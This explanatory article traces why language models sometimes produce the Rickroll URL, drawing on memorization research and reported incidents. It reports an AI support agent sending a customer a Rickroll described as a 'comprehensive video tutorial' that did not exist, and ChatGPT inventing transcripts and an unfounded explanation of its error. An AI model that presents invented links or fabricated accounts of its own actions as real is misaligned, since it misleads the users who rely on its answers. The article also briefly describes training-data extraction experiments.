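# Why language models that invent web links sometimes produce the Rickroll

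## What is the Rickroll link, and how can a language model invent a link?

A Rickroll is a prank in which a link presented as something else leads to the music video of "Never Gonna Give You Up", a 1987 hit by the English singer Rick Astley. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes link to the video without anyone intending a prank. A user asks for a video, the model writes a YouTube address in the correct format, and the address turns out to be that of Astley's video. The company Lindy, for instance, found that its AI assistant had sent the video to a customer who wanted a tutorial. Many other addresses that models make up do not work.

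The prank comes from 4chan, an anonymous message board. Users there already had a trick called duckrolling, in which, according to the meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, a link with a sensational title led to a picture of a duck on wheels. In May 2007 Shawn Cotter, a nineteen-year-old in the US Air Force, posted a link on 4chan that he claimed led to the trailer for the video game *Grand Theft Auto IV*, but it led to Astley's video. *We're Never Gonna Give Up Thanking This Master Sergeant* (2022), an article on Military.com, credits him with inventing the prank. YouTube played the trick on its own visitors on April Fools' Day 2008. Cotter's link was not the address that people now recognize on sight, which belongs to the official upload of October 2009. That upload passed a billion views in 2021.

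### What is in the address

Each part of a web address, or URL, narrows down the destination. MDN's *What is a URL?*, an introductory page for web developers, compares the parts to those of a postal address, with the domain name as the town, the path as the building and the parameters as extra details such as the apartment number. In the Rickroll's address, the domain is `youtube.com`, the path is `/watch`, and the only parameter is `v=dQw4w9WgXcQ`. Every regular YouTube watch address has the same domain and path, so only the parameter, like an apartment number, distinguishes one video from another.

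The video ID is the part of a YouTube address that identifies the video. Google's documentation for advertisers defines it as the 11-character string in the address (*YoutubeVideoIdentifier*). YouTube's shorter address for sharing contains the same 11 characters. Tube Archivist's *URLs* explains that this video-archiving program can identify a video by those characters alone.

Those characters are an opaque identifier, which means that nobody can work them out from the video's title or subject, or work out the subject from them. YouTube gives each video a random 64-bit number and writes it in digits, upper- and lower-case letters, hyphens and underscores, according to *Understanding the Characteristics of Internet Short Video Sharing* (2007), an early study that crawled the site for three months. There are 2<sup>64</sup> possible numbers, about 18 quintillion. Some researchers query random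 IDs to get an unbiased sample of YouTube, but according to *TubeCensus* (2026) this takes a great deal of computing, because with so many possible IDs, finding any video at all takes an enormous number of guesses.

A program that generated valid video IDs at random would produce the Rickroll's once in 18 quintillion attempts, so luck does not explain why models write it. If a model writes `dQw4w9WgXcQ` and the string is not in the conversation or in a search result, it comes from the model's training text.

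Many news sites build their addresses out of ordinary words. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), in a guide to the parts of a URL, uses the term slug for the end of the path that identifies the exact article, and notes that it often comes automatically from the article's title. A readable slug is something a model can get nearly right without ever having seen it. In June 2024 a reporter for Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, asked ChatGPT for the first article to expose the use of copyrighted novels in Books3, a dataset for training language models. ChatGPT correctly named the magazine, *The Atlantic*, and the writer. Here is the path of one of the real articles, with the path that ChatGPT supplied underneath:

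```
technology/archive/2023/09/books3-database-generative-ai-training-copyright-infringement/675363
technology/archive/2023/09/books3-dataset-ai-copyright-infringement/675324
```

The section, year and month in ChatGPT's link are correct, and the words are sensible. Anyone who knew how the magazine writes its links and what the article was about could have come up with them. The number at the end, like a video ID, can't be worked out that way, and ChatGPT's version is off by 39.

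ChatGPT gave the same reporter an address for the *Financial Times* investigation of Wirecard, the German payments company that collapsed in 2020. The address had the right domain, then `content`, then 32 digits and letters with hyphens in the proper places, but the page did not exist. Because the newspaper's address format has no words describing the article, general knowledge about Wirecard doesn't help a model produce the right string, just as knowing what a good cookery lesson looks like doesn't help it produce the lesson's video ID.

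### One token at a time

A language model does not fetch an address as a unit. It writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a long random-looking string takes several of them. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) sets out the procedure. Training on an immense body of text yields a network that assigns a probability to every token that might come next, given the tokens so far. A sampling rule picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again with the longer text. The probability of a whole string is the product of the steps:

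$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, and the bar means "given". In practice, each probability also depends on the text before the address, such as the user's request.

Suppose that each character of a video ID is one token. If the ID never appeared in the training text, the model has little basis for preferring one character to another, and its chance of producing that exact string is about that of a blind guess. If the ID appeared many times, each character makes the next one close to certain. At 99 percent per character, a model that has written the first character will complete the remaining ten correctly about nine times in ten (0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.90). The 99 percent is only an illustration, and real tokens are usually longer than one character, but the contrast does not depend on either assumption.

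No step in this procedure compares the finished address with the web, and the network has no separate list of addresses to consult. *Aspects of human memory* examines a kind of network that has no special memory component, so anything it remembers must come from the way it processes text. A model without a search tool therefore writes correct and invented addresses in the same way, and cannot open either to check it. It may also fail to warn the user of this. In March 2024 Anthropic, which makes Claude, added a sentence to the model's system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation) stating that Claude "cannot open URLs, links, or videos". Anthropic's Alex Albert, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, said this was to keep Claude from "thinking" that it could.

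Search tools change this when the model uses them. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* explains that ChatGPT answers from what it learned in training when it doesn't search, and can cite live pages when it does. Search is now on by default, but the model may still answer without it. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) reports that automated systems decide for each query whether a search is worth the cost and delay, and that the companies do not disclose how. It gives an example from January 2026, when US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, ChatGPT told the magazine *Wired* that this had not happened. Two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web when asked the same question and answered correctly. A request for a video presumably may or may not trigger a search too, so it is still worth understanding how models answer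 from memory alone.

### What can become of a link

When a model does write an address, there are four possible outcomes.

The model may have recalled the right page, a possibility that explanations on user forums tend to leave out. In *ChatGPT Providing Broken or Outdated Source Links*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one contributor explains that language models do not store links as references and create them "out of 'thin air'". The first claim is fair, but the second is too strong. *Large Language Models are Built-in Autoregressive Search Engines* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers showed GPT-3, a model from 2020, a few example questions with matching addresses, then had it write addresses for new questions. On WebQ, a standard set of factual questions, close to 90 percent of the corresponding documents contained the correct answer. The examples in the prompt helped,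 and a document can contain the answer without being the one page somebody wanted. Still, GPT-3 could not have come near that figure without some usable memory for addresses.

A model can also give an address that never existed. A user started another thread on the OpenAI forum, *Why doesn't text-davinci-003 return valid YouTube or TikTok video hyperlinks?*, after asking one of the company's early models for the best short video to teach fifth graders multiplication. One of the links had the video ID `g_U6q3m6IbU`, which has the right length and uses the right characters. The user gave it as an example of links that led to error pages or had odd formats.

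A link that leads to an error page was not necessarily invented, because real pages disappear. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) look up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed and the link is stale. If it has none, they count the address as hallucinated, which is reasonable but not certain, because the archive has gaps. By this test, between 3 and 13 percent of the addresses cited by ten models and research agents were invented. All ten systems could search the web, and all are from before the present generation.

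The model may also have copied the address from the user's message or a search result. This is the safest case, though a search index can be out of date. Rao and colleagues found that about 10 percent of the links from OpenAI's research agent failed, but 65 percent of those had once been real pages, which they take as a sign that the agent had retrieved them. In Nieman Lab's tests, links that ChatGPT placed in parentheses, a format OpenAI had introduced for web browsing a few months earlier, were right much more often than links elsewhere in its answers. ChatGPT may have copied the links in parentheses and composed the others, but OpenAI declined to explain the difference. Copying and recall are hard to tell apart from outside. For example, ChatGPT gave the reporter a correct link to *Politico*'s story on the leaked Supreme Court decision on abortion, which it could have either copied or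 recalled.

An invented link can also lead to a real page that is the wrong one. Using ChatGPT without web browsing, the Nieman Lab reporter asked for the first investigation of sexual misconduct allegations against the film director Bryan Singer. ChatGPT correctly named *The Atlantic* but dated the article October 2014 instead of 2019. It supplied a link despite also stating that it could not browse the web. The link redirected to an *Atlantic* story from October 2014 about Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, probably because the number at the end of the address happened to belong to that story. The made-up Books3 address also redirected to a real article, from the same month as the one the reporter wanted.

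The Rickroll is an outcome of this last sort, but while the model in the Singer case seems to have landed on a real page by accident, the Rickroll's ID is far too long to produce by chance. The model reproduces the ID exactly, and the only error is that the address doesn't match the request. A reply in the forum thread about YouTube links illustrates this, perhaps on purpose. To show how models hallucinate, its writer suggested that a model asked for the address of "Never Gonna Give You Up" "might make up something like" a YouTube link ending in `dQw4w9WgXcQ`, which is the video's real ID. A model that gives this link to a user who wants Astley's song has recalled it correctly. The same link would have been invented for the user who wanted a multiplication lesson, in the sense that the model had no address for that page and wrote one anyway.

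The usual measurements therefore miss the Rickroll. Rao and colleagues count an address as hallucinated only if it fails to load. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar method and classes any address that loads successfully as valid. Astley's video loads every time, so an automatic check of this kind would pass a Rickroll as a working citation. Somebody has to click on the link or recognize the video's ID to notice the mistake. This is one reason so much of the evidence about Rickrolls from language models is anecdotal.

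We need to explain why a model with no link to give writes one anyway, when it could reply that it has none, and why the link it writes is the Rickroll. Repetition of the address in the training text partly explains the choice of link, but not why the model writes one. A model could have memorized the Rickroll's ID and still write it only for people who want to hear the song. A model that invented links freely but had never encountered this ID would send its users to error pages instead.

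## Which AI systems have sent people the Rickroll?

Only a few people have described getting the Rickroll from a language model that nobody had told to send it. Their accounts involve a customer-service agent, a ChatGPT plugin and two coding assistants, and the quality of the evidence varies widely. The best account comes from the head of the company whose software sent the link.

### Lindy's video tutorial

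Lindy sells software for building AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as scheduling meetings or answering email. The company uses one of these agents for its own customer support. In August 2024, a customer asked for video tutorials. The agent emailed back a link to what it called a "comprehensive video tutorial", according to PC Gamer's *I can't decide whether I want this AI customer service chatbot Rickrolling*. The link led to "Never Gonna Give You Up".

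Lindy had no video tutorials at the time. Its founder and chief executive, Flo Crivello, described the incident on X on 19 August, in a thread that Futurism's *Literally f\*cking Rickrolling our customers* quotes. He was at first delighted that the agent had sent a video, then remembered that there was no video to send and realized that "Lindy is literally fucking rickrolling our customers". He attached a screen recording of the email and its link. The link text hid the address, so even a customer who knew the Rickroll's video ID would have had no warning.

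Crivello told the story again some months later on Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, in *Agents @ Work*. Lindy's staff check the support agent's emails after it sends them, and they caught this one when they clicked on the link. They wrote to the customer straight away with what Crivello calls "the right link", although he doesn't explain what it was and the company had not yet made its tutorials. By his account, the customer had not yet opened the agent's email and never reacted to it, so the customer may never have seen the video.

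### How often it happened at Lindy

The published counts differ. Digital Watch's short news item *AI quirks lead to Rickroll incident* puts the total at two, and Futurism reports that it had apparently happened one other time. Crivello recalled on the podcast that a search of the company's logs had found, he thought, "three or four other instances" from before the tutorial email, which would make four or five in all.

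The most likely explanation is that the lower count came first. Crivello told Latent Space that he checked the logs after his post went viral, so he may have talked to the press before he had the results. But he didn't mention the earlier count, and he gave the later one from memory. The podcast's co-host, Swyx, thought even three or four was "surprisingly low".

It is hard to know whether Lindy's agents sent Rickrolls at a low rate. To calculate the rate, we would need to know how many times somebody asked an agent for a video that the agent didn't have. Dividing by the total number of emails would be misleading, because most emails have no place for a video link. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agents sent 100,000 emails, that 50 of these answered a request for a missing video, and that five of those 50 contained a Rickroll. The rate would be one in 20,000 across all emails, but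 one in ten among replies to those requests. Crivello has not published the figures needed to calculate the second rate.

The search of the logs may also have missed some cases. Crivello doesn't describe how it was done, but if his staff looked only for the usual video ID, they would not have found links to other uploads of the same song.

It is also unclear whose agents sent the earlier links. Lindy's customers build their own agents on its platform, and Futurism reports that Crivello told the technology site TechCrunch he had fixed the problem for every Lindy by adding a line to the system prompt. If the search also covered all of these agents, some of the earlier links may have gone to people who had never heard of Lindy. Some of those people may not have known they were dealing with software. Crivello said on the podcast that customers often give a scheduling agent its own Google account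 and have it wait before replying, so that the other person won't guess it is an AI. Anyone who got a Rickroll from such an agent would probably think a colleague had sent it as a joke, and would have no reason to report a fault.

### Could Lindy have staged it?

PC Gamer raised the possibility that the episode was a publicity stunt. No outsider has confirmed the story. The press reports trace back to Crivello, who had a product to sell, and a recording of an email can't show how the email was written.

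Still, a stunt seems unlikely. The story got a lot of attention, but it is about Lindy's product giving a customer false information, which is a strange thing for a company to advertise. When Crivello retold the story, he also made it less impressive by volunteering that the customer hadn't opened the email. The behaviour itself is not in doubt, because *LLMs and rickrolls* (2024), a blog post whose author first came across the link by accident, describes getting it from several models.

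### Which model wrote the email

Nobody has firmly established which language model the support agent was using. FutureParty, a newsletter, calls Lindy "ChatGPT-powered" but gives no source. It also mistakenly refers to Crivello as a woman, so its claim probably isn't based on inside knowledge. *LLMs and rickrolls* mentions a company, almost certainly Lindy, whose assistant ran on GPT-4. But in its account the company learned of the problem from reports about its customers, whereas Crivello's staff found the link themselves.

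Judging by Crivello's remarks, the tutorial email could have come from an Anthropic model or an OpenAI one. Users can choose a different model for each step of a Lindy's work, and in the agents he demonstrated for Latent Space, he had picked Claude for one step and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for another. He was enthusiastic about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released two months before the incident. He said Lindy didn't use GPT-4o (the transcript has "4.0"), because he thought it was bad at working as an agent. Whichever model wrote the email is now several generations old.

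We also don't know what information the model had. In the first version of Lindy's product, the user typed instructions into one large text box, and the model decided whether to consult the company's knowledge base, a store of documents for answering questions. Crivello complained that this could always go wrong. In the redesigned version, which reached users around the time of the incident or shortly after, a user can make the agent consult the knowledge base every time. If the old version handled the request for tutorials, the model may have replied without looking anything up. If the new version handled it, the model may have searched the documents, found no video, and still had to write a reply.

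A Lindy can find real videos if someone sets it up to. One of Crivello's agents searches YouTube every week for the latest episode of a podcast he follows, transcribes it and emails him a summary. The support agent presumably had no search step, since a YouTube search for tutorials on Lindy's software is unlikely to have returned a Rick Astley video.

### Mishra's transcript

An earlier case, from May 2023, involves a transcript instead of a link. Mishra (2023), an education researcher, describes on his blog trying Video Insights, a plugin that let ChatGPT get information about online videos. He gave ChatGPT the YouTube address of his recent talk at Brigham Young University. The first summary was completely wrong, but the second was pretty good. He then asked for a transcript and got several in a row that had nothing to do with his talk.

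When Mishra pointed this out, ChatGPT used the plugin again and responded with an apology for "a mix-up with the video IDs". According to the reply, the transcript he had received was for "Never Gonna Give You Up". The reply also included a request for the correct link to his talk, although he had already supplied it. Mishra published a screenshot of the exchange.

The screenshot does not show what ChatGPT sent to the plugin, so it is unclear from it whether the model or the plugin made the mistake. There is some reason to suspect the model. According to *Video Insights* (2023), an entry in a plugin directory, the plugin took a video ID for YouTube and a full address for other sites. ChatGPT generated that description, so it is weak evidence, but another directory's entry, also called *Video Insights*, lists separate functions for YouTube and for other sites too. If the plugin worked this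 way, the model had to copy the 11-character ID from Mishra's link and pass it on. If the model wrote `dQw4w9WgXcQ` instead, the plugin would have returned Astley's transcript without making any error itself.

But the plugin's developer could also have caused the error. A programmer who needs a sample video for testing might well choose the Rickroll, and the plugin could have fallen back on that sample when a request failed. Or ChatGPT's instructions for using the plugin might have included the sample video's ID, and the model could have copied it from there. Both explanations are guesses.

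It is also possible that the plugin never fetched Astley's transcript. Mishra describes the bad transcripts as random sentences and doesn't mention lyrics, which he would surely have recognized. The plugin may have returned the song only on the last attempt, just before the apology, or ChatGPT may have invented the mix-up, as it seems to have invented the earlier transcripts. ChatGPT's explanation of its mistake is also generated text, so its account of the video IDs deserves no special trust.

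Mishra suspected that the plugin worked from YouTube's automatic captions, and thought this was why it could summarize a video but not transcribe it. But captions are already close to a transcript, so this explains little, and it doesn't explain why Astley came up. Perhaps the simplest explanation is that the model supplied the wrong video ID, but only a record of the request could confirm that. Nobody can repeat the experiment, because OpenAI has replaced plugins with custom versions of ChatGPT.

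ChatGPT never sent Mishra a link to the song, so it didn't Rickroll him by the usual definition, though he asked in his post whether it had.

### Claude Code's dummy page

A more recent story involves Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A user was working on a software project that would involve videos, and Claude Code built a mock-up of a page, with made-up content relevant to the user's interests. The page included two video links that were presented as something else but led to the Rickroll.

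This account comes from a copy of the user's post that litchralee, a member of the discussion network Lemmy, shared in a programming humour forum. The copy is undated, but the incident apparently happened in April 2026. In a comment, litchralee suggests that some readers voted the post down because they recognized the name of Mike Masnick, the writer who coined the term "Streisand effect" and a board member of the social network Bluesky. The comment implies that Masnick wrote the original post, which is plausible. The evidence is second-hand and includes neither the page's code nor the two addresses, so it is much weaker than Crivello's recording or Mishra's screenshot.

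If the story is accurate, Claude Code's mistake was milder than the Lindy agent's. Lindy's customer wanted a particular kind of video and would have relied on the link. A dummy page only needs a working video link until the developer puts in the real one, so Astley's video would do as well as any other. But the links had false descriptions, so a developer who didn't click on them could have published them by mistake.

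The two links also shouldn't count as separate evidence, because once Claude Code had put the Rickroll on the page, it was probably more likely to use the same address again.

### The Copilot anecdote

People also say that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that suggests how to continue what a programmer is typing, has completed a partly typed YouTube address with the Rickroll's video ID. No dated post, screenshot or named witness seems to support the story, so it is best to treat it as an anecdote.

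It is believable, because Copilot does suggest web addresses. *Github Copilot suggesting links*, a blog post, compares real links with Copilot's suggestions. The results were mixed. For a link to Wikipedia's article on patent medicine, Copilot suggested the article on quackery, which the blogger thought was "not bad". For another link, it suggested a nonexistent page on the blogger's own site.

One of Copilot's suggestions was a YouTube video of "The Myth of the Genius Programmer", a talk from Google's 2009 developer conference. The original link went to the blogger's own article, "Don't be clever, be clear". The blogger couldn't see the connection, though both titles seem to warn programmers against showing off. The video exists, so Copilot did supply a working YouTube address that the blogger hadn't used. This makes the anecdote about the Rickroll more plausible, but it doesn't confirm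 it.

### What the cases have in common

In the Lindy and Claude Code cases, the text called for a video link, but the model had no particular video to link to. Lindy's tutorials didn't exist, and the videos for the dummy page were still to come. The same would be true in the Copilot story if the programmer had typed only the part that every YouTube watch address shares.

Mishra's case is different because he had given ChatGPT the address of his talk, so the model only needed to copy the video ID. If the model did send the Rickroll's ID to the plugin, then a model may write the Rickroll's address even when it has the right one.

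We can't tell from these cases how often models link to the Rickroll rather than other wrong videos. People notice the Rickroll because they know the song, and they share the story because it is funny. If Lindy's agent had sent its customer an unrelated cooking video, Crivello might have corrected the mistake in the same way, but his post would probably not have gone viral.

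## Why is this one address so well memorized?

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text. For each token, a program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more likely to follow the text before it. The program repeats this for trillions of tokens, including those in web addresses, so each time the Rickroll's address appears, the weights shift a little towards reproducing it.

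The size of the shift depends on how well the model already predicts the text. The standard measure of error for one token is the negative logarithm of its probability:

$$L_i=-\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The network scores every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability $p$, training pushes its score up in proportion to $1-p$. Suppose again that each character of a video ID is one token. The first time the ID appears, the correct character has a probability of about 1 in 64, and the push is 0.98. Once the probability reaches 99 percent, the push is only 0.01. The model therefore learns most of the ID from the early repetitions. Later ones mainly keep the model from forgetting it, because training on other text in the meantime changes the same weights.

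A video ID doesn't describe the video, so a model can learn it only from copies of the ID itself. If thousands of articles discuss a video but few of them print its address, a model could describe the video in detail and still might be unable to reproduce its ID.

### How many repetitions does it take?

The earliest good test, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), used web addresses. The paper examines three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2. The model's training text included a document from Pastebin, a site for sharing plain text, in which someone had compiled links to Reddit discussions to tag frequent posters. Many of the links appeared repeatedly. Each ended in an opaque six-character ID and a readable, shortened version of the discussion's title.

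The researchers gave each model the part of such a link before the ID and generated 10,000 continuations. They counted a link as memorized if any continuation matched it exactly. They report results for 13 links, which occurred between 8 and 359 times. The largest model, with 1.5 billion weights, reproduced all ten links that occurred at least 33 times and none of the three that occurred 17 times or fewer. The medium model, with 345 million weights, reproduced four links, and the smallest, with 117 million, reproduced none.

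The researchers then made the task easier by supplying the six-character ID and searching more thoroughly for likely continuations. The medium model produced four more links, and the smallest produced one, the link that occurred 359 times. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the more thorough search may account for some of the medium model's improvement, so the results don't show that it had learned the titles and was missing only the IDs.

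Thirty-three repetitions is not a reliable threshold for memorizing a link. The sample was only thirteen links from one document, and the medium model missed a link that occurred 72 times while reproducing one that occurred 56 times. The same paper describes a random string of 87 characters that GPT-2 reproduced although it occurred only ten times in the training text. The researchers found that string by searching 600,000 samples of GPT-2's output for memorized text, so it shows that ten repetitions can be enough but not that they usually are.

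Their search also found 50 memorized addresses that led to live pages, many of them containing random numbers or characters. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reported the same thing in a commercial product, the model then behind ChatGPT. Its researchers spent about $200 to extract more than 10,000 memorized passages, and the output included working addresses with random strings that the model was very unlikely to produce by chance.

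In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test on GPT-Neo, a family of models whose training text is public. They grouped passages by how often they occurred in that text, from twice to about 900 times, and took 1,000 passages for each combination of repetition level and length. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether its most likely continuation matched those 50 tokens exactly.

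Each time the number of repetitions doubled, the share of passages that the models completed correctly rose by about the same amount. The model with 2.7 billion weights completed 53.6 percent of the passages that occurred 100 times, when given 150 tokens of context. Each tenfold increase in the number of weights raised the share completed correctly by 19 percentage points.

Any model could easily complete some of those passages, such as a list of consecutive numbers, so Carlini and colleagues also tested GPT-2, which was trained on different text. It completed about 6 percent of the same passages, compared with 40 percent for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of the difference must come from memorization. A video ID would hardly need this correction, because it has no pattern to extend.

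The test was harder than producing the Rickroll link in one way and easier in another. The model had to reproduce fifty tokens, far more than a video ID, so it had more chances to go wrong. But it was also given the exact words that preceded the passage in training, whereas a customer who writes to a support agent isn't quoting a web page from the training text. Exact context helps a great deal. The largest GPT-Neo model completed 33 percent of the passages with 50 tokens of context and 65 percent with 450.

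High repetition didn't guarantee success either. Carlini and colleagues found passages that the largest model failed to reproduce exactly, even though they occurred thousands of times in its training data. In many of these, the only errors were in characters that didn't affect the meaning. But every character matters in a video ID, and a model that got 10 of the 11 right would have produced a dead link.

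### Why the most common strings pull ahead

These tests measure whether a model can complete a string when prompted with the text before it. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how often a model produces a string unprompted. They let models with between 117 million and 1.5 billion weights write freely, then searched the output for 100-character strings from the training text.

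A string that occurred ten times in the training text appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as a string that occurred once. If a model simply reproduced the proportions of its training text, the ratio would have been ten. Written as a formula, with $d$ for the number of occurrences, the frequency in the output grew roughly as

$$f(d)\propto d^{3}$$

over that range. The exponent is only a reading of the average, but the curve rose faster than the number of occurrences for every model that Kandpal and colleagues tested, and for strings of different lengths.

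The models produced even common strings less often than they occurred in training, and the shortfall was worst for rare strings, which almost never came out. If the same is true of YouTube video IDs, the thousands that each appear a few times in the training text would almost never appear in the output, and the handful that appear constantly would account for nearly all the real IDs that a model writes from memory. No one has measured this for video IDs, and the relationship must flatten out eventually, because no string can make up more than 100 percent of the output.

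### What controlled experiments add

All of these studies relied on repetition that already existed on the web, and text that people copy often may also be easy to learn for other reasons. License notices and advertising slogans, for example, are both widely copied and simple. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by training their own models. They inserted passages from books, invented biographies and test questions into a large body of English web text, choosing at random whether each item would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. If the model remembers items that appeared 256 times better than items that appeared once, repetition is the only plausible cause.

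The model with 8 billion weights needed fewer repetitions to memorize an inserted string than the one with 1 billion. Memorization also depended on the string's share of the training text rather than its raw count. Wei and colleagues trained one set of models on 100 billion tokens and another on 500 billion, with the same insertions, and the models trained on more text remembered them less well. So 33 occurrences in GPT-2's smaller training text make memorization much more likely than 33 in a modern model's.

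The timing of the insertions also mattered. The finished model had forgotten the copies when they all came in the first quarter of training, but it remembered more when they all came in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. A model can therefore forget a string that appears in a single burst, while a string that recurs throughout training is regularly reinforced. Developers generally shuffle their training text, so a link that appears on many pages will recur throughout training.

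Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books into training text equally often. They expected models to memorize the popular ones better, because the rest of the training text would discuss them more. Popularity made no noticeable difference in the smaller model and only a slight one in the larger. If the same is true of videos, the Rickroll's billion views do little to explain why models know its ID, because viewing a video, unlike pasting its link, produces no text.

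### The homework key

The closest parallel to the Rickroll comes from GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot. In July 2021, soon after GitHub opened a trial of Copilot, the programmer 0xabad1dea tried to get it to reveal secret keys, the long random strings that programs use as passwords (*Risk Assessment of GitHub Copilot*, 2021). Copilot usually made up something in the right format, either an obvious placeholder such as "1234" or a string that looked random at first glance but mostly alternated between digits and letters.

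But one of its suggestions was this:

```
36f18357be4dbd77f050515c73fcf9f2
```

Copilot produced a 32-digit hexadecimal string that appears about 130 times on GitHub because it was part of a homework assignment. The string encodes 128 bits, twice as many as a YouTube ID, so Copilot can't have produced it by chance. 0xabad1dea thought a single exposure was very unlikely to be enough for Copilot to memorize such a string, and concluded that anything that appears on GitHub more than 100 times probably isn't secret anyway.

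With both the key and the Rickroll, the model had to fill a gap with a random-looking string, usually had nothing suitable, and sometimes produced the one that people had copied most. The key was easier to miss, because few people would recognize a homework key on sight, and without a search on GitHub it would have passed for another made-up string. It is only one example, though, and the person who found it was looking for memorized keys and recommends opening a pane of ten suggestions to find them.

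GitHub studied Copilot's memorization of code in 2021, using 453,780 suggestions the tool had made to GitHub employees. An automatic filter picked out suggestions that shared at least 60 consecutive words or symbols with public code. After the researcher removed repeats, standard lists and other uninteresting matches, 41 cases of recitation remained. In all 41, the recited code appeared in at least ten files, and in 35 it appeared in more than 100. Training used each file only once, so the number of files is a fair measure of repetition.

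These figures don't measure how many snippets appear in 100 files without Copilot ever reciting them. The filter would also have missed a lone web address, which is much shorter than 60 words. Still, the pattern agrees with the experiments. GitHub also found that Copilot recited mostly near the start of a file, when it had little specific context. Having little context may also affect which link a model writes.

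### How common is the Rickroll's ID?

A blogger who searched GitHub for `dQw4w9WgXcQ` found more than 91,000 uses, about 700 times as many as for the homework key. GitHub is only one site, and people mostly use it to share code.

The GitHub count is a rough guide to what models learned from. Copies of the same project inflate it, some of the uses may be newer than the models, and AI companies leave out much of GitHub when they assemble their training text. A count in the training text itself would be much better, and existing search tools would make it easy to get for models whose training text is open. Nobody seems to have published one for this ID.

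Even so, the number is large enough to be informative. *Hubble* found that memorization depends on a string's share of the training text. Among the models trained on 100 billion tokens, the larger one needed only 16 insertions of a biography to choose a missing detail from a list nearly every time, provided the prompt contained the rest of the biography. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many. The same share of its training text would be 2,400 occurrences, and the highest level in the experiment, 256 insertions, would correspond to 38,400. If a modern model's training text contains even half of the copies on GitHub, the Rickroll's ID is above both levels, even without counting the rest of the web. This calculation is crude, because choosing the right detail from a list is easier than writing it. On the other hand, the largest models have many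 more weights than the ones in the experiment and should need fewer repetitions.

Social media adds a great deal more. Brandwatch's *Never Giving Up On Rickrolls* (2022) counts how often people shared the video on Twitter, Reddit, Tumblr and discussion forums. In the first three months of 2022, somebody posted it about every ten minutes, or roughly 52,000 times a year. On April Fools' Day that year, the interval fell to 21 seconds. Brandwatch, which sells tools for monitoring social media, left out posts that named the song or the singer, so nearly all of those counted should be pranks. It is unclear how many used the original upload's ID, or how many ended up in any model's training text.

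The habit was well established before then. In *25 popular links that people just won’t stop submitting to Reddit*, Alfonso reports that the software engineer Max Woolf analyzed 41 million Reddit submissions from August 2011 onwards and found Astley's video among the links people submitted most often.

AI companies routinely remove duplicates from their training text, but the usual methods can leave these copies in place because they look for duplicate pages or long duplicate passages. Carlini and colleagues, for example, discuss a model whose developers had deleted repeated strings of 50 tokens. Such a filter would miss a video ID shared by two otherwise different posts because the ID is too short.

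### Is the ID a single token?

When Lindy's founder told the story about the customer-service email on Latent Space, co-host Swyx said he wouldn't be surprised if the whole ID were one token, given how often people use it, but then doubted this because of its length. If the ID were one token, a model could produce it in a single step and would never get it partly wrong.

The idea is reasonable, because a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, assigns single tokens to many common strings. Developers build its vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly joining the pairs that occur together most often. The results can look arbitrary. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) shows that GPT-2's tokenizer treats the number 127 as one token but splits 677 and the word "Tokenization" into two tokens each.

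In GPT-2's case, the published code of the tokenizer rules out a single token for the Rickroll's ID. Before it joins anything, the program cuts the text wherever a letter meets a digit, and no token can extend across a cut. The ID falls into five pieces:

```
dQw   4   w   9   WgXcQ
```

The video ID therefore takes at least five tokens, and at most 11, because every character has its own token. The true number is probably nearer 11, since `WgXcQ` doesn't turn up in ordinary words. OpenAI's published tokenizers for GPT-4 and GPT-4o also separate letters from digits. Some companies keep their tokenizers private, so one of those could treat the whole ID as a single token, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

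A model has to make several correct choices in a row to write the Rickroll's address, and this is easy once it has memorized the video's ID.

### A link that goes with everything

Repetition explains how a model can store the ID, but not why the ID would come up in a reply about software tutorials. Models reproduce most memorized strings only when the prompt resembles the text that originally surrounded them. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* gives an example with the digits of pi. When GPT-2 always chose the most likely token, it continued the prompt "3.14159" correctly for 25 digits. With the prompt "pi is 3.14159", it got 799 digits right, so it had stored many more digits than the first prompt retrieved.

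Most video addresses appear near text that describes the video. A link to a lesson on long division appears next to words about long division, so a model that has memorized its ID should mainly produce it when the conversation is about arithmetic. The Rickroll's address is different because the prank only works if the link appears to lead to something else. Alessio, the other host of Latent Space, said the link has "pretended to be so many things". Cotter's original promised a video game trailer, and others have promised film news, leaked documents or an answer to the previous person's question.

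Brandwatch describes Rickrolls from a wide range of posters. One Reddit user posted more than 400 between September 2019 and February 2020, replying to threads on any subject with what looked like a relevant link. An account that parodied the film magazine *Variety* got thousands of shares for its Rickrolls. The companies Discord, Reddit and Slack have tried the prank, and so has the US senator Ted Cruz. The most prolific poster was a Reddit bot that had posted 18,000 Rickrolls since 2019, all disguised as a link to the same discussion group.

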